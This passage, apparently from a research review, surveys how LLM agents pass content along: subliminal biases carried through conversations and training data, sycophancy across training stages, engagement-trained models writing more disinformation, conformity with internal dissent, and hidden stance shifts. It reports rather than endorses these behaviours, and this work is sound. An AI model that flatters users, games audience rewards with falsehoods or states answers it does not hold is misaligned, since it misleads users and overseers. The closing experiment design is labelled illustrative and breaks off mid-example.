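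| Animal | First agent | Second agent | Third agent | Sixth agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Chimpanzee | 217.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The effect weakened along the chain, and by the sixth agent it was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals. In the other study, the action texts kept a nearly constant success rate because agents copied them into their files. Here, each agent had only its conversation, and nothing restored the preference to its original strength.

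A test of truthfulness produced much smaller effects. Weckbecker and colleagues chose numbers that made the model slightly more or less accurate on questions about common misconceptions, and passed the numbers along a chain of three agents. On average, accuracy differed between the two groups of numbers by 1.0 percentage point in the first agent and 0.4 in the third. Explicitly telling the model to be misaligned lowered its accuracy by 15 points. The first version of the paper had "viral misalignment" in its subtitle. The version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, *Thought Virus*, refers to "spreading subliminal biases" instead, which fits these results better.

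The agents discussed the number openly, and only its effect on the animal preference or the accuracy was hidden. The first agent had instructions to promote the number, and each agent had to write to the next. The experiment therefore shows that a conversation can change more than its visible topic, but it doesn't show that a hidden preference makes agents more likely to share. The link between a number and an animal also depends on the model, so a chain of agents running on different models could pass on the number but lose the preference.

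Filters that look for harmful content would probably miss such a change, because the messages contain nothing harmful. A warning about self-spreading ideas might stop it if agents treated enthusiasm for a number as a request to pass something on. No one appears to have tested this.

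## What does training contribute?

An agent's response to a post depends on the text in its context and on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining on a very large collection of text produces a base model, which only continues text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers to instructions, and preference training adjusts it towards answers that people or other models rated higher. Some developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task.

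Training could make a model more likely to pass content on in at least four ways, and experiments could test each one.

| Possible cause | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human posts in pretraining | The base model already prefers to share what people share | The preference appears only after later training |
| Preference training that rewards agreeable, long or polished answers | Sharing rises at this stage, especially for posts that others endorse | Sharing is just as common before this stage |
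| Reinforcement learning towards audience response | The model shares more of what its training audience liked | The model writes more popular posts but shares as before |
| Training on other models' output | A model trained on an eager sharer's text shares more than one trained on a reluctant sharer's | The two models share equally often |

No one appears to have tested these predictions on sharing decisions. The closest evidence is about whether models agree with what they read and how they write for an audience.

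### Imitation of human posts

Pretraining text includes social media, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out, so a base model has processed many human posts and replies. If it imitates them, it should favour the content that people favour. The in-group bias in Hu and colleagues' base models fits this prediction, but those models were completing sentences rather than choosing posts.

Some agents almost never reshare, such as La Gatta and colleagues' agents with only an identity profile, and imitation doesn't easily explain why. One possible reason is that a plain repost adds no words, so pretraining text may contain many posts but few records of people choosing to repost. Later training may also have favoured writing over reposting.

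A model's skill at predicting human reactions wouldn't settle what training contributes. *Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?* (2025) asked models whether a particular user would retweet, quote or rewrite a trending post. Ignoring the post was not an option, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can predict when people ignore a post.

### Does preference training make models agree?

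Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt or affirm the user's views. Researchers often blame preference training, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. If that is right, the same training might make an agent more likely to endorse and share what others support.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The first of its three tests challenged a model's correct factual answers with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. The second measured whether the model sided with an opinion the user had stated, and the third whether its personal advice flattered the user or spared their feelings. The table gives the average score across the three models, where higher means more sycophantic.

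| Test | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flattering or sparing the user | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

For opinions and advice, most of the increase in sycophancy came with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy in these models. But the example answers used in fine-tuning may come from other models already trained on preferences, so human ratings could still contribute indirectly.

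The effect of preference training also depends on whether the challenge names an alternative answer. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), OLMo 3 7B agreed with challenges that named no alternative 12.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 31.6% after preference training. When the challenge named one, the rates were 97.5% and 96.7%, so agreement was already close to its maximum before preference training.

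### Influence and firmness

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain another reason why studies disagree. A model changes its answer only if a suggestion has more influence than the model's initial lead for its own answer. They measured both, using multiple-choice questions and 13 versions of models from five lineages. (A lineage is a base model and the models trained from it.) The initial lead is

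gap₀ = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

and the influence of a suggestion, which they call the push, is the amount by which it reduces that gap.

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and another answer 30%, a lead of log(60/30), or about 0.7. Its post-trained version gives them 90% and 3%, a lead of about 3.4. If suggesting the second answer reduces both leads by 1, only the base model changes its answer. Someone who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that training had made the model less open to influence.

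Every base model was already sensitive to the source of a claim that appeared in the prompt before the question. A professor's claim moved the answer more than one from an unreliable source, and post-trained models ranked the sources in the same order. Post-training did make models more likely to give way in conversation. When a user simply objected to an answer, the base models mostly kept it, while every post-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than its base.

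Yang and colleagues' base models often gave way, but this result and Yao and colleagues' can both be right because the tests differed. Yang and colleagues used up to four rebuttals, some with supporting arguments or citations, and had a second model grade free-form answers. Yao and colleagues used a plain objection and read the answers from the model's probabilities.

This distinction suggests that an agent's response to a feed showing who endorsed a post may come mostly from pretraining, while its response to another agent that keeps urging it to share something may come mostly from later training. This is only a hypothesis, because neither study included a decision to share.

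Post-training can also strengthen what the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, in a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The ten early heads with the strongest effect in the tuned model had less than half that effect in the base model (0.116 against 0.051). The components that retrieved the answer barely changed.

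There is less evidence about training that rewards long or polished answers. Such training could explain why Peng and colleagues' agents favoured quotes over plain reposts, or why models prefer machine-written text. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same choices before and after preference training.

### Training a model on simulated engagement

Ordinary preference training rewards good answers to instructions. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023), a study of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, points out that this differs from rewarding posts that get clicks and comments. Researchers have since trained models directly on audience response.

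Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, presented one such method at the data-mining conference KDD. They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to write posts that would spread through a simulated network. Each user in the network had an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). The model completed a phrase such as "Cats are the most", and a sentiment classifier placed the result on the same scale. A user who saw the post engaged with it if its score was within 0.2 of their opinion, and that user's followers then saw it too. Once the spread had stopped, the program calculated the reward:

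R = √(f × |A|)

Here |A| is the number of users who engaged and f is a readability score, which estimates the school grade a reader needs to understand the text. With f at 9, a post that engages 100 users gets a reward of 30, and one that engages 400 gets 60. The reward also rises with f, so the formula favors harder text. A separate penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its original output.

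In most of the simulated networks, the model learned to write posts that engaged far more users than those it wrote before training. It learned fastest when users held positive opinions, which suited its usual tone. With a negative audience, it switched to negative posts. The method also worked within one-sided communities from two real networks on X, one discussing Brexit and the other an Italian referendum. On the full Brexit network, the model had favoured the positive side, so the researchers trained it on each community separately.

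The simulated users responded only to a post's sentiment, so the reward could not favour truth, humour or novelty. The experiment shows that a model can learn to match an audience's opinions when a fixed rule rewards it for doing so, but is much weaker evidence of what a model would learn from real users.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), the two language models being trained, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played the audience, 20 users with different biographies, who compared two posts about the same article, gave their thoughts and chose one.

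The researchers tried two training methods. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on the posts that won a majority and the reasoning the model wrote before each one. In the second, they also trained it to predict the users' comments. They tested the models on 1,024 new articles and used GPT-4o to check the posts for harmful content. A 50% win rate would mean no improvement over the original model.

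| Model and training | Win rate against original | Posts with disinformation | Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, winning posts | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, winning posts and comments | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, original | | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, winning posts | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, winning posts and comments | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

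In the paper's most striking result, disinformation rose 188.6% when Qwen was trained on posts and comments, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. In one example, the article gave a death toll of at least 78, but the trained model's post gave it as 80. Llama's disinformation fell under both training methods, even though its posts became more popular.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with users described by age, education, income and similar traits. Win rates rose again, but disinformation increased only for Qwen trained on posts and comments, by 77.4%. Training for popularity can therefore make a model less truthful, but the size of the effect depends on the model, the method and the audience. In the study's other two tasks, populist campaign messages and misleading sales pitches increased more consistently across audiences.

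The researchers also tested one of the sales models on people, who preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They ran no such test for the social media posts, so the gains there might partly reflect GPT-4o-mini's preferences.

*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) found that a language model asked to make news articles more engaging also made them more polarising, even without further training.

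### Writing for an audience is not choosing what to share

Both training experiments rewarded the model for writing engaging posts. The program published whatever the model wrote, so the model never had to decide whether someone else's post was worth sharing. It might still have learned something useful for that decision, particularly when El and Zou trained it to predict readers' comments. But a model that is good at writing popular posts could also share less, if its own posts earn more reward than sharing other people's.

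An experiment on sharing would give the model a feed and let it repost an item, write its own post or do nothing. The reward would be the engagement that followed. Without a limit on posts or a penalty for unpopular ones, the model could learn to repost everything. As a control, researchers would also need to train a second model with the same rewards randomly reassigned among its actions. If both models shared more after training, the audience's response would not explain the increase.

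### How subliminal learning works

Subliminal learning, which Weckbecker and colleagues adapted to conversations between agents, is an effect of training that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. The usual experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, to love an animal such as cats.
2. They ask it to continue short lists of random numbers, for example to add ten values to "192, 437, 362, 144, 711".
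3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a second copy of the same original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student model often names the teacher's animal, but how often depends heavily on how researchers fine-tune it. In Feng, Springer and colleagues' *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), students trained on 25,800 number lists named cats 87% of the time when training adjusted only a very small set of added weights, and 3% of the time when it adjusted all the weights.

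If a tendency to share can pass between models in this way, developers could transfer it without including any posts about sharing in the training data. No one appears to have tested this. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because a student model that talked more about sharing would not necessarily share more. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual tests cannot distinguish a learned preference from a concept that merely comes up more often.

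### What the proof covers

Cloud and colleagues' proof applies when the teacher and student models start with identical weights. The teacher takes one small training step towards the trait, and the student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs. Here is the central argument for the simple case where training the student reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs.

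Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and the student's weights change by

δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · δ = η |JΔ|²

A small training step moves the student partly in the same direction as the teacher's change whenever the teacher's training has changed the outputs the student is copying, and never moves it against that change. The teacher's change improved its performance on the trait, so the student's step also improves the student's performance.

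For example, suppose a model outputs the number 3a + b, where a and b are weights, and b also influences its choice of animal. The teacher's training raises both weights by 1, which raises its output by 4. With a learning rate η of 0.05, the student's a rises by 0.05 × 3 × 4 = 0.6 and its b by 0.05 × 1 × 4 = 0.2. Training the student to copy only the teacher's number therefore also shifts its choice of animal.

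*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the proof does not guarantee this alignment over many steps, as the student's weights move away from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that continued alignment helps produce the transfer during longer training of a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The proof also doesn't directly cover experiments in which the teacher gets its trait from a prompt, since a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. For those, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt acts like a direction added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar direction.

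### Tests of its limits

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect depended on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In their tests, transfer was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Feng and colleagues found that the peak at an intermediate number arose because Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every number of added weights. When the rate suited each number, the smallest sets of added weights transferred the preference best. Training the whole model also transferred it when the training data contained 500,000 number lists.

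Nief and colleagues also found that the effect of training depended on the system prompt. In one comparison, a student named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, 19.9% with a different one and 12.9% with none. A sharing tendency acquired this way might therefore be weak in an agent whose harness supplies a different system prompt.

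Researchers also disagreed about whether teacher and student must share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued in August that they must. In October, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer without a shared starting point. The study used the small base models Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal, and the typical gain in those cases.

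| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different initial weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia models with both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

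Every type of pair exceeded the controls more often than chance would explain. Transfer in these models therefore does not require a shared starting point, but it is much stronger with one. For Pythia, the largest effects between different models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

Part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher starts its answers with each number. Tang and colleagues built new lists by drawing numbers at random using only those frequencies. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in the Pythia models, but 5% to 36% in the OLMo models, so the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, probably matters more in OLMo.

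### Isolating the effect of training

Models from different companies differ in their pretraining text, architecture, size and every later stage of training, so comparing their behaviour cannot show which of these caused a difference. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), for example, five of six models moved towards their peers' choice, while Llama-3.1-8B did not. Preference training could be the reason, but so could anything else that distinguishes Llama from the others. Models also differ in how readily they adopt self-propagating ideas, and the cause is unclear for the same reason.

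Even models from one family can differ in more than one way. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compared Qwen3.5-4B with Qwen3.5-9B on a simulated social network and found the larger model more active in several settings.

Comparing successive versions of one model removes many of these differences. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared 741 saved versions from 30 lineages, including models trained differently from the same base. Perez and colleagues compared retelling by two models and their base versions, but there seems to be no comparable study of sharing decisions.

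Comparing successive versions of a model can show when a behaviour appears, but each training stage changes the data, the method and the amount of training together. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers could make three copies of one fine-tuned model. They would train the first on ordinary preference data, the second on the same pairs of answers with the preferred answer chosen at random, and the third only on pairs whose answers were equally long and equally agreeable. All three would then see the same posts and decide whether to share them. If sharing rose only in the first copy, that would point to the reward for length or agreement. If it rose in the first and third but not the second, some other quality that the ratings favoured would be responsible.

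Including the base model requires one more control. It has no chat format, so it may respond differently simply because its prompt looks different. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* partly addressed this by also testing the tuned model with the base model's phrasing. In a sharing experiment, researchers could give every version the same plain text and compare the probabilities of "share" and "ignore" as the next word. They could then run the tuned versions again in their normal chat format to measure how much the format changes the decision.

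## What has been found inside the models?

No published study appears to have read or altered a model's activations while an agent decided whether to repost, vote on or reply to a post. In the nearest experiment, on the "viral persona", Papadopoulos and colleagues shifted the activations of two models, which made agents contact another agent more often. Baumann and Starnini's yes-or-no prompt would suit such work because the decision appears at a single point in the text, but they recorded only the answers.

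Researchers have looked inside models for the causes of behaviours that could contribute to sharing, such as copying text from the context, shifting character and yielding to other agents. This evidence is indirect, because a model may not use the same components when it decides whether to repost.

### How probes and steering work

A language model processes text in layers. At every position in the text it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to that list. Call the list at one layer and position h. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of its numbers:

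score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as posts an agent shared and posts it ignored, and adjust the weights w and the constant b until the score separates the two groups. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) turns the score into a probability. If h had only two numbers, 3 and 1, with weights 1 and −2 and a constant of 0, the score would be (3 × 1) + (1 × −2) + 0 = 1 and the probability would be 73%.

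*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that a probe on layer 15 of Gemma-3 detected sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy. Probes on individual attention heads found a clear signal in only a few, mostly in the middle layers.

High accuracy shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups, but not which information it is or whether the model uses it. If an agent's shared posts were all longer than the ones it ignored, a probe for sharing could succeed by reading length alone. A probe might also read a post's like count perfectly in a model that ignores like counts when choosing what to share.

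Steering tests for influence by changing the activations:

h′ = h + α × d

Here d is a direction, a list of numbers as long as h, and α sets how far to push h in that direction. A common way to find d is to take the average activations for responses that show a behaviour and subtract the average for responses that don't. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states the method's assumption that the two groups differ in the behaviour but not in anything unrelated to it. If the shared posts are longer than the unshared ones, the direction for sharing will partly be a direction for length.

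Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large pool. People can often interpret these features. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of sycophancy, steers a model by adding a scaled feature direction to the residual stream.

In the two-number example, pushing by 2 along the direction (1, 0) changes the activations from (3, 1) to (5, 1). The probe's score rises to 3 and its probability to 95%, but this follows from the arithmetic and would happen even if the change had no effect on the model's behavior. If the agent then shares more often, this shows that the push can influence its choice. In normal use, the model may still reach the same choice in a different way, because a strong push can produce activations that ordinary text never would.

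Steering may fail only because the researchers chose a poor direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared three steering directions for capitulation, in which a model gives up its answer after a user objects. The most effective direction came from example replies that explicitly stated agreement or disagreement, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake." It also disrupted the model's output the least.

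### Agents in a closed loop

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to content when agents respond only to one another's messages. Three copies of a model talked without a topic, a task or any outside information. Each copy could see its recent conversation and draw on older messages from a memory store. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in three runs of 1,000 rounds each.

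Kong and colleagues converted the text of each block of ten rounds into an embedding and measured its distance from the first ten rounds as 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is 0 when two embeddings point the same way. Vocabulary kept growing, but the distance from the start rose at first and then levelled off, averaging only 0.192 over the last 500 rounds. Separate runs of the same model also stayed fairly close to one another. They call this combination of new words and a limited range of meanings semantic collapse.

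A conversation can keep moving to new subjects that are equally far from where it started, so a steady distance from the start doesn't prove that it is narrowing. The researchers therefore also calculated a Vendi score, which measures how widely and evenly the meanings in a stretch of text are spread. It fell by 0.020 between the early and late parts of the conversations (95% interval 0.003 to 0.038). In a separate comparison on six topics from Reddit, human discussions scored 0.313 higher than model-written text of the same length. The evidence that agents explore a narrower range than people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their range shrinks as they talk.

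The level at which a conversation settles is partly predictable. Kong and colleagues fitted the curve

D(t) = L × (1 − e^(−γ(t − 1)))

to the first 50 rounds of each run, where D(t) is the distance from the first round, L is the level that the curve approaches and γ is the speed of approach. The curve predicted the average distance in rounds 951 to 1,000 with a mean error of 0.060, and the predicted and actual levels had a correlation of 0.69. This resembles the attractors in Perez and colleagues' retelling chains, although here no one had asked the agents to retell anything. The models did not all settle in the same place. A classifier could still identify which of the five had written a round of text with 97% accuracy.

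### Thirteen attempts to widen the range

The researchers tried thirteen kinds of change, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. They changed the temperature and the length limit, forbade agents to repeat recent content, removed the agents' memory, changed how it was retrieved, and wrote new prompts and personas. They also mixed different models, used versions with weaker safety training, changed the number of agents, switched to other simulation software, added unrelated text, and tried steering and reinforcement learning. No change reliably widened the range of coherent content. Most combinations of model and condition had three runs, so the tests could have missed small improvements. The table shows four of the attempts.

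| Change | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0 to 2 | Phi-4 | About 36 times as many different words, but distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02 |
| Unrelated text added every 30 rounds | GPT-4-mini | Content shifted briefly, with no lasting change |
| Steering against sycophancy | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No detectable change in diversity |
| Reward for moving away from earlier content | Qwen-7B | Runs differed more from one another, but the text became repetitive and often nonsensical |

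Kong and colleagues used steering to test whether agents converge because they agree too readily. They built a direction from 2,000 questions, each with one answer that matched the user's stance and one that didn't, and steered layer 20 the opposite way. The model's preference for the matching answer fell by 58%, but its conversations were no more diverse.

This makes sycophancy a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out, because the steering left much of the preference in place and had side effects. When asked if it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, the steered model began its reply with "No" and then called the statement a mathematical fact. A better argument against sycophancy between agents is that a single model responding only to its own output levelled off similarly.

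In the reinforcement-learning experiment, the model wrote six candidate messages at a time and received a higher reward for those that differed more in meaning from recent and early messages. It moved far from its starting point within the first rounds, but the gain measured from rounds 11 to 20 was small and not statistically significant. The reward therefore taught the model to produce odd text rather than a series of new ideas.

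The experiment with unrelated text is the closest to retransmission, because it tests whether agents keep discussing a subject introduced from outside. The agents didn't, but the software put the passages only in the prompt and never in the agents' memory, so the passages could last only if an agent mentioned them in a message. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, agents could save a planted text in a file, and it often lasted.

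### Copying text from the context

Kong and colleagues suggest that conversations settle because models keep returning to whatever the context already contains. One component that could do this is the induction head, a type of attention head that Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in detail in 2022. If the text contains "blue lantern" and the word "blue" appears again, an induction head attends to "lantern", the word that followed "blue" the first time, and makes it more likely to come next.

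To look for this process, the researchers fed conversations back through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and recorded its attention. They first identified its induction heads using repeated sequences of random words. They then looked for places in the conversations where a word had already appeared with one usual continuation and some less common ones.

The four strongest heads put 21.4% of their attention on earlier examples of the usual continuation and 12.9% on comparable examples of other continuations. Across 759 such places, the model ranked the usual continuation first 61% of the time. The usual continuation's log-probability was on average 3.92 higher than the alternatives', or about 50 times as likely. The more attention the heads put on the usual continuation in a given round, the more likely the model was to predict it (r = 0.62). This attention also increased slightly over the conversation.

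These results show that the heads copy in conversations as well as in random sequences, but not that copying makes conversations settle, because the researchers didn't rerun the conversations with the heads disabled. Other parts of the model could also produce the predictions, because they would favour a common continuation anyway.

Kong and colleagues also cite the disappearance of rare words. After 200 rounds, 92% of the words that had been most common early on were still in use, compared with 17% of the rarest. But rare words would drop out sooner even if the agents drew words at random with fixed frequencies, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of any internal process. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) instead studies repetition through sparse-autoencoder features, which researchers can also use for steering.

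Induction heads could help an agent copy a self-propagating text word for word into its persona file or a new message, but no one appears to have tested this. They are a less natural explanation for reposts, because the agent only names the post and the platform duplicates the text. A model might therefore copy text very well and still rarely share posts.

### Shifts of character

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found directions for character traits such as sycophancy by comparing a model's activations under instructions that encouraged each trait with those under instructions that discouraged it. They used the directions to monitor and steer the traits.

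If some traits make an agent more inclined to pass content on, shifting the model along those traits' directions could make it more likely to share. The viral-persona experiment only partly tests this, because its agents had no post to share or ignore.

More work exists on other kinds of choices. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) steered agents running on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in four tasks. In one, 40 agents chose between 50 guaranteed tokens and a 50% chance of winning a prize. The researchers varied the prize from 10 to 180 tokens to find how large it had to be before an agent took the risk. In another task, agents accepted or rejected an offered share of 100 tokens, and if they rejected it, both sides got nothing.

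The study used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active during these choices, and trained probes on examples of risky or altruistic behaviour. Steering with either method often changed behaviour more than a simple persona prompt did. This advantage shrank when the prompt also contained worked examples or asked the model to reason step by step.

The lottery is similar in form to a sharing decision, since the agent picks one of two options and the researchers vary a single number. Replacing the prize with a count of endorsements could show whether steering changes how many endorsements an agent needs before it shares. A direction for risk-taking might also affect sharing if models treat sharing an unverified post as a gamble, but this is conjecture.

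### Yielding to a majority

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) asked six frontier models to fill in missing words after reading what other participants had supposedly chosen. All six conformed. On average, conformity rose as the group grew to five and changed little between five and ten. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that could reliably solve the tasks on their own conformed 10.4% of the time, well below the 32% that Solomon Asch measured in people in 1951. Each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for models in general.

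An unsure agent may sensibly treat the majority's answer as evidence, which psychologists call informational conformity. But *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that models may also adopt a majority's answer when they know the correct one. Normative conformity means going along to be accepted. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* compared internal vectors for the two kinds of conformity and suggests that they may come from different mechanisms, even though the resulting answers look the same.

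Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for what remains of an agent's own view after it gives in. They used facts that require an unstated intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, for example, a model has to work out that the country is Spain, although no one mentions Spain. The agent first answered alone. Three scripted agents then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. (Capital cities illustrate the method well, but agents almost never gave in on them, so the results come mainly from other facts, such as the country where a person was born.)

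The researchers checked whether the activations still represented the intermediate step at the start of the second answer. They used a Jacobian lens, a fixed calculation that translates a middle layer's activations into the words they would tend to make the model produce later. Unlike a linear probe, the lens needs no labelled examples of the property being studied. They measured how often the right intermediate word was among the lens's top 100 words, then subtracted how often an unrelated word was. A score of 0 means no trace of the intermediate step, and 1 is the maximum.

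| Model | Gave in, own first answer visible | Trace of the original step | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace of the original step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The traces come only from agents that gave in to the majority. Even with their first answer hidden, agents running on all four models still represented the step that led to the correct answer while they stated the majority's answer, so they must have worked it out again from the question.

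Ni and Zou then added the direction for the original step to the activations of agents that had given in. At the strength that worked best, Qwen3.5-4B returned to its original answer in 41% of cases, against 8% when they added the direction for an unrelated word. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, a less certain difference. Adding the direction had essentially no effect on Gemma or Llama. Gemma's trace was about as clear as that of the larger Qwen model, so two models can represent the same information about equally well but respond differently when researchers strengthen it.

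A missing trace is also hard to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a particular answer regardless of what they believed, the trace nearly vanished in three of the models. Those agents didn't need to work out their own answer, so the loss of the trace doesn't show that they had changed their minds.

This suggests that an agent might repost a widely endorsed claim while its activations still contain information that contradicts the claim. Other agents would then count the repost as another endorsement. No one appears to have tested this with posts, and agents may not check facts at all when deciding whether to share.

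Whether agents can see their earlier answers also matters for cascades. Baumann and Starnini's agents had no record of having declined a post before. Showing them their earlier refusals would make them give in less often, and cascades would be smaller, if their model behaves like Qwen3.5-4B. Cascades would be larger if it behaves like Llama, which gave in more often when it could see its own answer.

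### Stances that change without a statement

An agent's view may also change without showing in what it writes. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracked such changes in networks of 18 to 42 agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or one of two Gemini 2.5 models. One agent, or two with opposing aims, tried to persuade the others about a policy statement. The other agents could post, comment, repost, quote, like or do nothing. The researchers completed 4,400 runs of ten rounds each, using 55 statements, five networks and two random seeds.

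After every round, each of the other agents answered a multiple-choice question about the statement with seven options, from full disagreement to full agreement. The researchers call this question a belief probe, but it reads the probabilities of the model's answers and not its activations. The stance is the average of the options, weighted by probability:

stance = Σ pₖ × (k − 1) / 6

where pₖ is the probability of option k. An agent that gives options 5 and 6 a probability of 50% each has a stance of 0.75. If the probabilities became 30% and 70%, its stance would rise to about 0.78, although one sampled answer might look the same as before.

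When two persuaders competed, each post an agent saw directly from a persuader was associated with a small shift towards that persuader's side, between 0.0025 and 0.0069. Over ten rounds, with about 50 such posts from each side, the shifts added up to between 0.16 and 0.32. Posts relayed by another agent were usually associated with smaller shifts, although for Gemini 2.5 Pro a relayed post from the opposing side had about the same association as a direct one. With only one persuader, the associations were close to zero and inconsistent. These are correlations, because the network and the recommendation system determined which posts each agent saw.

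The agents rarely mentioned these changes. Only 0.18% of their messages said that an opinion had reversed and 0.11% that one had hardened, while 12.4% softened an earlier position. A researcher who read only the messages would therefore have missed much of the change.

Agents that later amplified a persuader's position had usually moved towards it on the stance question first. This is the closest evidence that a hidden change in the model comes before a decision to pass something on. But the software gave each agent a persona text based on its current stance score. Once the score had risen, the prompt described the agent as more supportive, which could have caused both the next answer and the repost. To separate a change in the model from the effect of the persona text, researchers would have to keep that text fixed while still measuring the stance.

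With a single persuader, GPT-4o agents that had directly seen its posts reposted less often than the others (5% of actions against 13%) and commented slightly more often (49% against 43%). GPT-4.1 agents mostly liked posts in both groups. An agent's stance and its choice of action can therefore change separately, so a probe that detects agreement with a post might not predict whether the agent shares it.

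## How could an experiment trace a sharing decision to its causes?

Suppose researchers want to know whether an alarmed tone makes an agent more likely to share a post, and which computation inside the model is responsible. No one appears to have run such a study from start to finish. The design below is an illustration, and its results are made up unless a source is named.

### Two posts with the same facts

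The researchers write posts in pairs. In one pair, the first post reads "Disaster: version 4.1 of the Tern library lets outsiders read private files. Version 4.2 fixes this." The second post only replaces "Disaster" with "Notice". Both report the same flaw and remedy, so the facts can't explain a difference in sharing.

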